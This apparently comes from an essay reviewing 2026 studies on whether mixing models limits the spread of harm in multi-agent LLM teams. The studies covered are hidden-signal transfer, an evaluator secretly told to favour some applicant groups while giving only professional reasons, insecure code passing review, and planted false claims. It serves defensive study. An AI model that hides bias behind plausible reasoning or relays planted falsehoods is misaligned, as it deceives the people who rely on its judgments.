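Suppose instead that agents of all four types repeat the number, but only one type is susceptible to its hidden meaning. Mixing models would then reduce the damage but not stop the spread. With R = 3, the number would still reach about 94 percent of agents, and about 23 percent of all agents would be affected, although the formula, with t = 0, predicts that the outbreak dies out. Unaffected agents would pass the number on, and a company that checked them for changed behaviour would find nothing wrong.

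### Bias that passes in plain language

All capable models understand ordinary language, so a well-written argument does not depend on accidental details of a model's internal workings, as hidden signals do. The self-spreading ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied also relied on open persuasion.

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of mixed teams. In one of its three tasks, four agents scored job applicants from 1 to 5, each judging a different aspect, such as experience or knowledge of the field. They then read each other's reasons and scored again, for five rounds. The researchers wrote 200 pairs of job descriptions and résumés and made 40 versions of each résumé, differing only in details such as languages and hobbies that hinted at the applicant's gender and ethnicity.

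For two rounds, one evaluator had secret instructions to favour some groups over others, justify its scores in entirely professional terms and write with confidence. The other evaluators' scores became biased too, and stayed biased after the researchers removed the instructions. Bias introduced in an early round affected the final scores much more than bias introduced later, when the panel had become harder to influence.

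Ganesh and colleagues then gave each of the four evaluators a different model and tried the biased instructions on each in turn. Unsurprisingly, the bias still spread, since the other agents saw only plausible remarks about a candidate's experience. They could adopt the bias without sharing any hidden association with the biased agent, or even noticing that the candidate's ethnicity had played a part. For harm of this kind, transfer between capable models may be close to 1.

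A coding task shows a different limit of mixing models. One agent wrote code, and four others reviewed it for security, correctness, efficiency and readability. Over several rounds, teamwork cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half, but some types of flaw became more common in the code that the reviewers approved. Several of these types, such as flaws that let an attacker redirect users to another website, appeared with many different models.

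The researchers used three models and tried all six ways of giving the writer one and the reviewers another, but certain flaws still grew more common. The writer made a mistake that the reviewers' model was also prone to miss, so no agent had to persuade another that unsafe code was safe. This was partly a failure from a shared cause, which making t smaller would not fix.

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that mixing models offers no noticeable benefit against these problems. Their results give stronger support to the claim that the harms persist in mixed teams than to the claim that mixing makes no difference. A mix could cut the transmission of bias by a third, for instance, and still leave plenty of bias. In all their teams, the agents shared their views with the whole team after each round, so the results may not apply to agents that communicate less.

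### False claims in uniform and mixed groups

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, compared uniform and mixed groups directly. Groups of six agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading each other's answers as they went. Some tests included attackers that planted false claims. The mixed group had two agents on each of three models. Without any defence, the results were:

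| Group | Reproduction number | False or unsupported claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six GPT-5.3 agents | 1.22 | 14.8% | 77.1% |
| Six DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents | 0.92 | 8.8% | 84.6% |
| Six Qwen3.8-Max agents | 1.01 | 10.4% | 82.4% |
| Two of each | 1.08 | 11.8% | 81.2% |

The average reproduction number of the three uniform groups is 1.05, slightly below that of the mixed group. If false claims had passed less easily between different models, the mixed group's number should have been clearly lower than this average. With t = 0.5, for example, the formula predicts about 0.7. The mixed group's observed number implies that t was about 1, so mixing the models averaged their weaknesses without adding any protection. A company that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro for every agent would have had fewer false claims than one that used all three models.

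This inference is shaky because Jamshidi's reproduction number adds up estimated probabilities that one agent adopts another's claim, rather than counting newly affected agents. Those probabilities are calculated from the speaker's confidence, the disagreement between the two agents and their positions in the network. Whether the agents run on the same model affects the result only indirectly, through their confidence and answers. The paper is also inconsistent in places, giving GPT-5.3's accuracy in the mixed system as 78.1 percent in one table and 71.9 percent in another, so the difference between 1.05 and 1.08 means little.

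The size and layout of the group had at least as much effect as its mix of models. In mixed groups, the reproduction number rose from 0.89 with three agents to 1.31 with twelve. In attacked groups of six, it was 0.86 when the agents formed a ring and 1.13 when each could read all the others. These results favour small groups and sparse links, but they partly follow from how the reproduction number is defined, since it adds more probabilities when there are more links.

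Jamshidi also tested a defence that checked claims against outside evidence, gave less weight to unreliable agents and disconnected the worst ones. It brought the reproduction number below 1 in every group, from 1.08 to 0.81 in the mixed group and from 1.22 to 0.91 among the GPT-5.3 agents. The defence lowered the number more in the worst uniform group than replacing four of its six agents with better models did.

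### More varied ideas

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favourable result in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, but they studied the variety of ideas instead of harm. Groups of three agents discussed a research topic and wrote a proposal. The researchers measured how varied the proposals from separate groups were with a score that estimates the number of distinct ideas. Fifty identical proposals would score 1, and fifty with nothing in common would score 50.

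They compared groups running entirely on DeepSeek-V3 with groups that combined it with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The effect depended on the roles they gave the agents:

| Roles in the group | DeepSeek-V3 only | Three models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior experts from different fields | 2.20 | 2.94 | +34% |
| A leader and two collaborators | 2.29 | 2.62 | +15% |
| First-year doctoral students | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |

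Only the first change was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that groups of experts, or groups with a leader, tend to agree politely and early, and that models with different habits disrupt this. The "students" already explored more widely, so using different models added less.

But these mixed groups covered only five topics, with 25 proposals on each. In a larger test of mixed student groups, with 50 proposals on each of all 20 topics, the score rose to 3.40, about 24 percent above the DeepSeek-only groups, and was higher on 19 of the 20 topics. The larger test is better evidence, so mixing probably helped the student groups too.

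The groups never communicated with each other, so this experiment is the closest of these to a set of sealed clusters. Every mixed group contained the same three models, yet the mixed groups' proposals differed more than those of uniform groups. Mixing models within clusters may therefore help keep separate clusters from all reaching the same conclusion.

Either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 may produce more varied ideas by itself, which could explain part of the gain. Chen and colleagues did not compare the mix with groups running on either model alone. More varied research proposals also may not mean more varied mistakes, since groups could propose very different projects and still all believe the same false claim.

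### Why the findings differ

The studies tested different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Other models may not share one model's association between a number and lions, so t is small. A confident argument about a job applicant works through its meaning, so t is large. The code flaws hardly needed to spread, because the models already had the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues measured whether groups came up with different ideas, which can happen at any value of t.

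The studies also vary in what they count as a difference between agents. Most agents in the hiring and research experiments shared a model but had different job titles, which is a weak form of difference. Models from different companies differ more, but the results for Gemma 4 and Qwen3 show that neither the company nor the model family reliably predicts which harmful behaviours will spread between them.

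A company therefore has to measure transfer for the harm it worries about. It could collect instructions known to work on one of its models and try them on the others. If 40 of 100 agents follow them on the first model and 10 of 100 on each of the others, t is 0.25. It would also have to check whether agents that resist an instruction still forward it.

With R = 3, four equally common models and a transfer of 0.25, the reproduction number is 1.3, so the mix alone does not stop the outbreak. Limiting each agent's contacts might lower R from 3 to 2, which would not stop an outbreak among identical agents either. Together, the two measures lower the reproduction number to about 0.9, and the outbreak dies out.
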